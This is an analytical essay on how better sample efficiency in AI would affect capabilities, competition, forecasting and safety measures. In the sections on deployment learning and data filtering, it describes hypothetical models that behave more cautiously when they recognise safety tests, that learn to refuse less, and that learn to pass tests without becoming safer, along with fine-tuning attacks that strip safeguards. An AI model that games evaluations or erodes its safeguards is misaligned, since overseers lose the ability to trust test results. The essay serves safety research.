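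Patel's main example of a deployed model whose parameters keep changing is Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers as they type. It handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions people accept. All of those requests train it to do the same thing, so it needs to learn only a little from each. Patel says he hasn't yet seen a deployed model learn different things for different users in this way. Such a model would have only three corrections to learn from at the haulage firm.

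## What better sample efficiency would do to capabilities, and who would gain

A model can't learn the haulage firm's job the way the analyst did. How much this matters depends largely on how many other firms want the same work done.

### Paying for training once

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines a person who has to read every public GitHub repository before she can program competently. Nobody would train her, because a human life is too short and she could work on only one project at a time. But a model that needs that much code is still worth training, because its developer can run many copies and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

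If it costs $F$ to collect data for a skill and train a model on it, and people then use the skill $N$ times, each use costs

$$\frac{F}{N} + c$$

where $c$ is the cost of running the model once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $F$ is $10 million. Over a billion uses, that comes to one cent each, and a learning method that was a hundred times cheaper would save less than a cent. Ten years of weekly summaries for one haulage firm is only 520 uses. Each would have to bear about $19,000 of the training cost, and the cheaper method would bring that down to about $190.

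An inefficient learner can still replace a lot of work if the work is common. Patel takes the revenue growth of AI companies as a sign of how valuable common tasks are. The LessWrong essay that corrected LeCun's figures goes further and argues that models could automate jobs rapidly even if they always remained 100 times less data-efficient than people. It argues that people would keep an economic niche only where automating the work would cost more than their wages, and where the work changes faster than developers can retrain a model.

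The arithmetic is sound, but it's hard to say how much work is similar enough across firms for it to apply. Thousands of firms want a weekly summary, and it can be worth training a model on the skills those summaries share, such as reading a table correctly. But the rule about leaving out a supplier's price applies at only one firm. Patel thinks that even software engineers deal daily with problems far from the training data, and he would bet that demand for engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now.

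### Where examples are scarce

*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) gives several examples of work that better sample efficiency would make practical. Some of this work relies on data that can't be expanded, such as the surviving fragments of an ancient language. Other work needs expensive data, such as medical test results, time on a robot that might break, or doctors' judgements. Efficiency could also help a team inside a government agency that has enough data but no support from its managers. If a prototype needs only a small sample, the team can show that its idea works before asking for more.

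AI research may be the most important case. According to Patel, the leading companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve the sample efficiency problem. Those researchers would themselves be inefficient learners. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research group Forethought, explains why that could make the work difficult. Today's models understand the transformer because they trained on millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that use it. The original paper wouldn't have been enough. When an AI system invents something equally important, no such material will exist, so the system might match human researchers at using existing techniques but fall behind them at using its own inventions.

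Developers could have the system write its own tutorials and examples, though this would take some time and compute. Forethought therefore expects data problems to slow AI research without stopping it, and would be surprised if they more than doubled the length of a rapid burst of automated progress. It bases this forecast on judgement rather than measurement. CL-bench gives some support to the worry about data, since the best model of late 2025 solved less than a quarter of tasks that depended on unfamiliar written material. But GPT-6 Astra wrote working simulators for games it had never seen.

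### Whether smaller firms would catch up

Tucker and colleagues examined whether better sample efficiency would help a firm with little data compete against one with a lot, and found that this is only partly true.

They write the performance that a firm gets from an amount of data $d$ as $f(d)$. More data always helps, but beyond some point each addition helps less. An improvement in efficiency replaces $f(d)$ with $f(g(d))$, where $g(d) > d$, so every firm performs as if it had more data than it does. This has two consequences:

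- **The access effect.** Any given level of performance takes less data, so more firms can reach it.
- **The performance effect.** Any given amount of data produces better performance, and this includes the leading firm's data.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, apply the same distinction to money spent on compute. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By then almost anyone could afford to train one, but the same advances also let the biggest spenders train better models. They conclude that capabilities spread over time, while large investors keep reaching new ones first.

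To see how this might work with data, suppose a model's excess loss, the part that more data could remove, is proportional to $D^{-0.28}$, where $D$ is the amount of data and the exponent comes from the original Chinchilla constants. A small firm has 1 unit of data and its rival has 100. The table sets the small firm's starting excess loss at 1.

| | Small firm | Large firm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
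| At the start | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Both learn ten times as efficiently | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Both get 9 extra units of data instead | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The tenfold gain cuts each firm's excess loss by about 48%. The difference between their losses nearly halves, but the small firm's excess loss is still 3.6 times the large firm's.

If customers will pay for a product only once the excess loss falls below 0.2, the large firm needs a threefold gain in efficiency and the small firm needs a gain of more than 300-fold. Wherever the threshold lies, the small firm needs 100 times the gain that the large firm does. If efficiency doubled every year, the small firm would reach the threshold more than six years after the large one. Tucker and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example of a product with such a threshold. An efficiency gain that lifts only one or two companies over the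 threshold could make the market more concentrated.

The last row of the table shows a different kind of improvement, which Tucker and colleagues model as giving everyone the same amount of extra data. They think this may describe transfer learning, in which training on one body of data helps with another task. Nine extra units give the small firm ten times its original data but the large firm only 9% more. A pretrained model that anyone can use has roughly this effect, so it should help small firms catch up more than a better learning algorithm would.

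A lower loss is also worth more to some firms than to others. If a better recommendation system raises engagement by 5% at every company, the company with the most users gains the most. In a market where the best product takes nearly all the sales, an improvement that leaves the firms in the same order doesn't change which firm gets those sales.

A natural limit on performance can help the followers. Pilz and colleagues point out that programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader has little room to improve. But small improvements near a limit can still be valuable. If a system performs a task correctly with probability $p$, the expected number of successes before its first error is

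$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is 99 when $p = 0.99$ and 999 when $p = 0.999$. Such a difference might not matter for sorting holiday photographs, but it would for approving payments.

All of this assumes that every firm can use the improved method. Patel cites an estimate by Epoch AI that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. He thinks they can keep up because data drives most progress, and competitors can collect training data by querying a public model, though they can't copy training tricks and design details that way. If he is right, a company that discovered a much better learning algorithm and kept it secret could have a longer lead than companies have today. Competitors could still copy many of the model's skills from its answers, but not its ability to learn new ones. The company could give away its advantage by publishing the model and the training method.

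Criminals and hostile governments would also gain abilities. Tucker and colleagues note that fake videos would be much less of a threat if each one required thousands of hours of footage, but a 2019 system could make one from 32 frames. Defenders would get better tools too, so the overall effect varies by field. According to Pilz and colleagues, dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the models of large investors, which gives society some time to prepare before those abilities spread. They expect that time to be useful in cybersecurity, where defenders can find and fix flaws first, but less useful in biotechnology, where attackers may have a strong advantage.

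It is less clear what would happen to the value of data. Tucker and colleagues say that if efficiency works like a multiplier, each additional example becomes worth more. That isn't true for the curve in the table. If $a$ is the gain in efficiency, one more unit of data reduces the loss by about

$$0.28\,a^{-0.28}\,D^{-1.28}$$

which *falls* by 48% when $a$ is 10. The value would rise only if returns to data diminished more slowly than they do here, or if the extra data took a firm past a threshold. A company might then have less reason to gather more information about its customers. But it could also infer more from what it already holds, such as whether someone is pregnant, and so might resist requests to delete it.

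### Three readings of the human gap

These models assume that efficiency improves by some known amount. The comparison with people suggests that a very large improvement is possible. Albert Gu points out in *More learning, less data* that human learning shows that some combination of learning algorithm, objective and architecture is more sample-efficient than current models. Human learning doesn't show how hard that combination is to find or how much compute it needs.

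**An undiscovered algorithm.** Steven Byrnes thinks that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has worked out yet. He doesn't expect language models to reach human-level general intelligence at any scale. But he guesses that with the right algorithm, a single gaming graphics card could run a system at that level, and even train it from scratch. He expects superintelligence to follow within two years of such a system first doing anything impressive, and possibly almost at once.

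Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups could then train such a system, so owning a datacentre or a huge collection of text would no longer protect anyone's lead. He still worries that the first such system could overpower all its competitors, because so little time would pass between a promising result and a superhuman one.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that the brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, despite having 100 trillion synapses. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good gaming card. But learning also takes computation, and one commenter on his work puts a human brain's lifetime total at very roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. A card that does $10^{14}$ operations a second would need about 95 years. Finishing in the two weeks or so that Byrnes expects would take about 2,500 cards, unless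 the brain's learning needs far less computation than this estimate implies.

Byrnes also says that he expects low compute more because of his view of what the brain calculates than because of sample efficiency. The evidence from learning tasks supports his claim that people can do something that known algorithms can't, since no machine has yet passed the test he proposed for learning to drive. But it gives little support to his claim about compute, because EfficientZero V2, the Slowrun ensembles and GPT-6 Astra all saved data by doing more calculation. An untried method might need less compute, but these results aren't evidence that one exists.

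**A distant goal.** In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) agrees that something fundamental is missing, but thinks general AI is very unlikely within five to ten years. Beyond that, Bouchard thinks nobody can say whether it is 30 years away or 120. The reason given is that language models have made no progress on six research problems: data efficiency, hierarchical planning (breaking a task into smaller tasks), continual learning, learning from video, generalization and reliability.

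One of Bouchard's examples is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. It first learned to imitate 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of continuous play at ten minutes a game, and then needed thousands of years of play against itself. Bouchard says 60,000 years, while the calculation in the LessWrong essay gives about 13,300. AlphaStar started with an untrained network, though, so these totals include learning things that a human player already knows.

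The claim of no progress doesn't fit the evidence from 2026. In ARC Prize's tests, Astra learned new games in fewer moves than people needed, and several reasoning models learned other unfamiliar games with about as much play as people. Bouchard's description is more accurate for learning that lasts beyond a session.

Even if the problem were completely unsolved, we still wouldn't know how long solving it would take. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* itself warns against extending a trend without a theory of what causes it. That caution should also apply to forecasts based on how little progress researchers seem to have made. Byrnes has said his position and Bouchard's are compatible. They agree on what the gap shows and disagree mainly about whether a missing idea is likely to take a long time or to arrive suddenly, and we can't settle that from the size of the gap.

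The LessWrong essay rejects the premise that Byrnes and Bouchard share. It argues that the comparison between people and machines is unfair, and that most of the gap disappears once you account for people's earlier experience, sensory input and brain size. It attributes the rest to a few methods that researchers already understand in outline, such as world models, replaying old experience and continual learning. These methods mostly save data by using more compute.

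The video-game experiments are good evidence that earlier experience helps people learn from fewer examples than machines need. The claim that it explains most of the difference is harder to defend, because in one experiment a gap of more than a hundredfold probably remained after allowing for familiar visual cues. Networks trained on as much language as a child gets still learn some grammar far more slowly than children do, and no experiment has shown that brain-sized networks would close the gap.

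There is also good evidence that saving data usually takes more compute, although the essay gives an exception. In the work on cellular automata, training a network first on about 160 million tokens of coloured grids helped it more than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of web text, and the network then learned 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one trained from scratch. According to the essay, such exceptions will probably become rarer as researchers use up the easy improvements.

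If the essay is right, the companies with the most compute would gain the most. The essay estimates that training a human-level system would take at least a thousand times the compute of the best consumer card, so governments could still oversee AI by tracking large datacentres. *Running* the finished model might take much less, possibly no more than one such card. In that case, small firms and criminals could use a very capable system long before they could train one.

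### Skills that need practice in the world

For some skills, even a millionfold improvement in sample efficiency may not help at first, because there are no relevant examples to learn from. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Tom Reed, 2026) argues that AI systems become good at what they get to practise, and that for most jobs there is no usable record of the work.

A programmer's work is text, so a repository contains the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He says Claude can write convincingly about strategy in the card game Dominion but isn't very good at playing it.

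He doesn't think simulation can fill the gap either. An AI system confined to a datacentre could improve its scores on tests of a skill without getting better at the skill, with no way to detect the difference. He notes that even in programming, human maintainers would reject nearly half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a popular test. In business, the missing facts may not exist yet, because nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until someone offers it to them.

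Forethought replies that this objection rests on confusing a trained network with the algorithm that trained it. DeepMind's AlphaZero algorithm learned both chess and Go, although a network it trained on chess can't play Go. Researchers designed the transformer for text, and it also works on images and sound. People can learn accounting, although human learning evolved in conditions very different from a modern office. So a company could develop an efficient learning algorithm on mathematics and programming, check that it also works on very different digital tasks, and then apply it to jobs outside the datacentre. The algorithm would still need examples of each job, but only about as many as a person does. If 1,000 workers in one occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras, they would produce over 300 years of experience in four months.

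This is a strong reply on the amount of data, if someone finds such an algorithm. Forethought isn't sure that training from scratch will ever be as sample-efficient as people. It has more hope for a combination of better in-context learning, synthetic data and entirely new methods, which many automated researchers could explore. The reasoning models' results on unfamiliar games also weaken Reed's claim about descriptions, since much of what helped those models came from reading, although they still had to play the games.

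The reply works less well for skills whose results take a long time to appear. Three hundred years of recordings made over four months don't show how any decision turned out after five months. A model would learn from them how a manager chooses whom to hire, but not which hires were still doing well two years later, unless the firm also had old records of similar decisions. Recordings also show only what followed the choices people actually made. To learn what its own choices lead to, a model has to make some and wait for customers or patients to respond. This part of the argument from practice holds however efficient the learner is, but it applies only to some skills, and human learners have to wait for the same results.

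Access to the recordings is another obstacle. Many firms now refuse to let an AI supplier train on their data, because the resulting model could help their competitors. Forethought expects that AI companies could overcome this by paying very high prices, or by training a separate model that only the firm that provided the data can use. Reed thinks businesses and governments with detailed records of real work have more power than they realize, and that European industry in particular could bargain with its data. AI companies might also take over whole industries to get the experience they need.

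Better sample efficiency would make the second kind of deal much more practical, since one firm's records might then be enough. Data owners whose competitors hold similar records would lose bargaining power, because an AI company would need to persuade only one of them. An owner with the only record of some process could bargain harder, as its data would become more useful and nobody else could supply it.

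## Whether abilities would be harder to predict

A developer that trained a very efficient learner on one firm's records might have little idea beforehand what the model would be able to do. How much harder prediction became would depend on whether the developer wanted to know the model's loss, its performance on a particular task, or its behavior once people were using it.

### Forecasting the loss

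Developers can forecast a large model's loss by extending a scaling law fitted to smaller models. A more sample-efficient method might have the same effect as multiplying the amount of data by a constant, which would shift the law's curve. It might instead change the law's exponent, so that the benefit grows with the amount of data.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the part of the loss that more data could remove is $D^{-0.25}$ under the old method, where $D$ is billions of tokens. One new method makes each token as useful as 2.44 tokens under the old method, which reduces this part of the loss to $0.8D^{-0.25}$. Another new method gives $0.8D^{-0.35}$. In a test on a billion tokens, both new methods give the same value, 0.8.

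| Training data | Old method | Constant gain | Better exponent | Data the old method needs to match the better exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.4 times as much |
| 100 billion | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 15 times |
| 10 trillion | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 97 times |

A forecaster who runs only that one test and keeps the old exponent will be right at every scale about the method with the constant gain. For the method with the better exponent, the forecast will be 1.6 times too high at 100 billion tokens and 2.5 times too high at 10 trillion, so the large model will turn out much better than forecast.

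The forecaster can avoid this by testing the new method at several sizes and fitting a new exponent, but the fit has to be accurate. Measuring 0.33 when the true exponent is 0.35 still makes the forecast 20% too high at 10 trillion tokens. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, they could not see a scaling law. With 256 combinations they found an accurate one, but they still warn that extrapolation compounds small errors.

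Most improvements so far have acted like the constant gain. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022) found this for most changes to how translation models are trained, and the changes Kim and colleagues tested with fixed amounts of text also left the exponent nearly unchanged. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested many of the past decade's improvements to language models. Most saved less than half the compute, and saved about the same fraction at every scale.

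The big exception was the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. These models had under 30 million parameters, so a developer who had compared the designs only at that size would have underestimated the transformer's advantage in larger models.

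Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that general features of today's networks determine the exponents, so near-term progress will come from the constants. A later result that year counts against the strongest version of this claim. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, made networks deeper partway through training, on the theory that a network learns simple patterns first and needs the extra layers only later. The compute saving grew from a factor of 1.55 at $10^{20}$ operations to 1.8 at $1.2 \times 10^{21}$, and they project a factor of 2.7 at $10^{25}$.

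Those savings are in compute rather than data, but they show that an exponent can change without making forecasting impossible. The new curve correctly predicted the loss of a model trained with eight times the compute of any run used to fit it. The exponent also changed only slightly. In their projection, the saving less than doubles while compute grows a hundred-thousandfold.

A learner that chose its own material might change the exponent more. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) reports that changing the dataset strongly affects the exponent, and a learner that kept looking for what it didn't know would in effect keep changing its dataset. Nobody has measured this for language models. If the sudden advance Byrnes expects came from an entirely new algorithm, outsiders would have no curve to extend, although its inventors could fit one from small runs.

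### Forecasting scores on tasks

A forecast of loss is useful only if the loss indicates what a model can do. A common way to convert loss $L$ into accuracy $y$ is an S-shaped curve:

$$y = b + \frac{a}{1+e^{k(L-L_0)}}$$

Here $b$ is the score from guessing, $a$ is how far accuracy can rise above it, $L_0$ is the loss at the midpoint and $k$ is the steepness. On an invented four-choice test with $b = 25\%$, $a = 70\%$, $L_0 = 2.5$ and $k = 20$, a model with a loss of 2.55 gets 44% right and one with a loss of 2.45 gets 76%. So near the middle of the curve, a small error in the predicted loss causes a large error in the predicted score.

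*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got worse, or showed no clear trend. Changing the text used to measure the loss could also reverse which of two training sets looked better for a task.

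Other studies have had more success:

- Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted accuracy directly from training compute.
- *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) describes predictions for a model with 32 billion parameters from a series of much smaller ones.
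- Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a network to forecast the rest of a training run from its first 20%, and compared it with S-shaped curves.

| Study | Basis of the forecast | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues, 12 tests | runs with as little as 1/6.7 of the compute | 2.0 (from 0.5 on easy science questions to 5.6 on school mathematics) |
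| *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* | models using 0.45% of the compute | under 3 on each of three steadier tests, more on noisier ones |
| Hu and colleagues, 66 tasks, trained network | first 20% of the run | 2.0 |
| Hu and colleagues, 66 tasks, S-shaped curves | the true later loss | 3.6 |

An error of two points is small enough for most planning. But Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curves only to runs that scored at least five points above guessing, so a developer can't use their method to predict when a model will first be able to do something. The tests are also mostly old and familiar. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, the S-shaped curves had about four times their usual error on unfamiliar families of models, even though the researchers supplied the true loss. Models trained with a new learning method would be at least as unfamiliar as those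 families.

The evidence is fairly reassuring for methods that only get more out of a fixed body of text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several ways of stretching limited data at several model sizes. Models with the same loss had about the same average test scores, however they reached that loss. But averages are easier to predict than scores on single tests. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that scores on individual tasks vary considerably from one saved copy of a model to the next, especially for small models.

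Loss is a worse guide to how well a model will keep learning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that some models with a lower loss after pretraining did worse on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. The weight decay that gave the lowest loss didn't always give the best final model. Heavy weight decay is one of the main ways to learn more from a small corpus, so a developer who tunes it by loss alone could misjudge what the model can later learn.

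This gap would matter more as models became more sample-efficient. If a model can learn a skill from three corrections, its abilities a month after release depend on who has been correcting it, which no curve fitted before training takes into account.

### When the model keeps changing after the test

Safety testers usually examine a finished model. They might ask it for help with a biological weapon and record how much useful information it gives. Their results apply to the released product because the developer has frozen the parameters, so people use the same model that was tested. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford AI Governance Initiative, 2026) points out that this is no longer true once a model's parameters change during use.

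The article describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, and it gets better at exploiting them, although nobody intended that. When it refuses a request, some users reply that they need the answer for legitimate testing. Because most of them are telling the truth, the assistant learns to refuse less often. It might also learn to recognize safety tests by their style and behave more cautiously in them than elsewhere.

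These are thought experiments, but some evidence supports the worry that ordinary learning can weaken safety training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied a safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. The safeguard quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on harmless encyclopedia articles.

That loss was a case of forgetting, so a system that had solved continual learning might keep more of its safety training through fine-tuning than today's models do. But it could still learn from its users that refusals are unwelcome, and learn this faster. If a developer repeats its tests after every 10,000 conversations, a model that needs 1,000 examples to pick up a habit could acquire at most ten habits between tests, while one that needs three examples could acquire over 3,000.

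Copies of a model would also diverge. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that companies might pay for a copy that keeps training on their own code, documents and messages. The developer would then have thousands of different models to test. If one copy in 10,000 had learned something dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 copies would include no such copy about 90% of the time. The developer would have to test about 30,000 copies for a 95% chance of finding at least one that had.

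Testers could keep testing the model. They wouldn't have to repeat every test, and *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, includes a register of how long each conclusion stays valid. Oxford AIGI objects that a model could learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer. Testers could largely prevent that by testing a copy and then deleting it, but this wouldn't help if the model had already learned from ordinary use what tests look like.

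Developers could also limit the updates. Oxford AIGI suggests requiring a new test whenever a model has changed too much from the tested version, logging what it learns, and separating the parts that can change from the parts responsible for safety. Choosing how to measure the change is difficult, because a small change in parameters can cause a large change in behaviour. For example, Wang and colleagues improved Llama-3's word learning by changing the numbers for just two tokens. Separation looks more promising, because methods such as sparse memory fine-tuning already confine new learning to a few hundred memory slots, which a developer could inspect or reset. But separation protects safety only if the new slots can't override the behaviour that the frozen parts produce.

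A third approach is to test how the system learns. Before release, testers could give copies months of simulated use, some of it ordinary and some from people trying to corrupt the system, and then run the usual safety tests on each copy. This suits a very sample-efficient learner, because a short simulation would be enough to change it. The results would apply to every later copy, provided the simulated users resembled the real ones. Researchers might also be able to check directly whether the internal mechanism behind refusals had survived each update, but Oxford AIGI acknowledges that the tools for this don't exist yet.

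Freezing a model also has risks. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of continual reinforcement learning, argues that a fixed model performs worse as the world changes, and that a system that keeps learning could adapt to new safety rules. That is a good reason to update models, but developers can do this in batches and test each batch before releasing it, as they do now.

### Notes and long contexts

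Today's models already have a milder form of this problem. Their parameters stay fixed, but their behavior also depends on their notes, their context and the software around them. Memory features in products such as ChatGPT and Claude summarize a person's past conversations and add the summary to each new one, so the same model starts with different input for each person.

A model's score can vary greatly with the harness, as it did when GPT-6 Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3 with two different ones. A safety tester who used the weaker harness would have underestimated the model.

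Oxford AIGI treats notes as a different kind of problem because someone can find and delete a harmful document, whereas nobody knows how to remove a harmful pattern reliably from a network's parameters. This is a good reason to prefer notes for on-the-job learning where they work well enough. But the original test is still incomplete, because months of notes that each look harmless can together lead the model to do something it never did without them. Testers can at least check for this by running the fixed model with samples of real or realistic notes.

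### Limits based on training compute

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that regulators and developers increasingly use quantities such as training compute to decide which models need extra safety measures. A legal threshold based on compute is easy to apply because a developer knows before a training run starts roughly how much compute it will take. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) explain that this approach assumes a model's abilities depend mainly on the compute and data used to train it.

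Whether better sample efficiency would undermine a compute threshold depends on how much compute it requires. The Slowrun ensemble saved data by using more compute, which the threshold would count. An algorithm that needed little data and little compute could produce a dangerous model far below the threshold. If the algorithm reduced compute by a constant factor, a regulator could divide the threshold by that factor. If the reduction grew with scale, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, no single correction would work for models of every size.

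Learning after release is harder to deal with. A model that was below the threshold at release might become much more capable through use, and learning from three corrections by a manager takes almost no compute. Goemans and colleagues describe similar gains from better software, access to restricted data, and more computation at run time. They report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

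They take seriously the objection that the underlying model still limits what these additions can achieve, and they want to supplement rules about models rather than replace them. One option is to make the company responsible for reviewing any new use that unlocks an unexpected ability. This would avoid having to decide which version of a changing model the law applies to. But it wouldn't cover people who modify an open model on their own computers, and Goemans and colleagues warn that licensing could favour established firms. Training compute is still useful for deciding which models to examine first, as long as nobody treats a low figure as proof of safety.

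### Removing dangerous text from the training data

Another safeguard is to keep a model from reading dangerous material in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by pretraining several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. (For safety, they used a fairly harmless stand-in for the most dangerous knowledge.)

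Their filter first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest version removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A less strict version passed the flagged documents from the final stage of training to a small classifier and put back those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

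The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed topics when they judged each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, perhaps by using clues in the options. Always picking the longest answer, for example, scored 46% on the original test. Their general abilities didn't noticeably suffer from the filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the relevant science. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. An attacker could train for longer, since the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. The researchers think getting enough good text would be harder, because the material they used came from a project that had cost over $200,000.

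This protection depends on models learning slowly. If a model learned a thousand times as efficiently, the same attack would need about 305,000 tokens, or two or three books. The filter would also have to be much more accurate. A fact that the filter misses in one document may do little harm when a model needs many exposures to learn it, but a model that needs only one exposure would learn it.

O'Brien and colleagues' experiments already include a small example of learning from very little. When they put a scientific abstract containing the answer into the context, the filtered models did well on the questions, as did the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking prevented this and worked well in combination with filtering. But no defence they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

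The questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract in front of them, so the test shows that the filtered models could find an answer on a page, not that they could plan laboratory work from a stack of papers. Someone who already has the right page may also gain little from a model that only finds answers on it. A model would be more dangerous if it could study the papers as an expert does and then solve problems they don't cover. Filtering would still force an attacker to obtain the papers, which is a serious obstacle if the material is secret but a minor one if it is online.

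A company that runs a filtered model on its own servers could use this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, access to a database of the removed material while everyone else uses the model without it. This works if the model doesn't retain the material after the session ends. If it did, the company would have to give the researchers a separate copy of the model and make sure nothing from that copy reached the public version.
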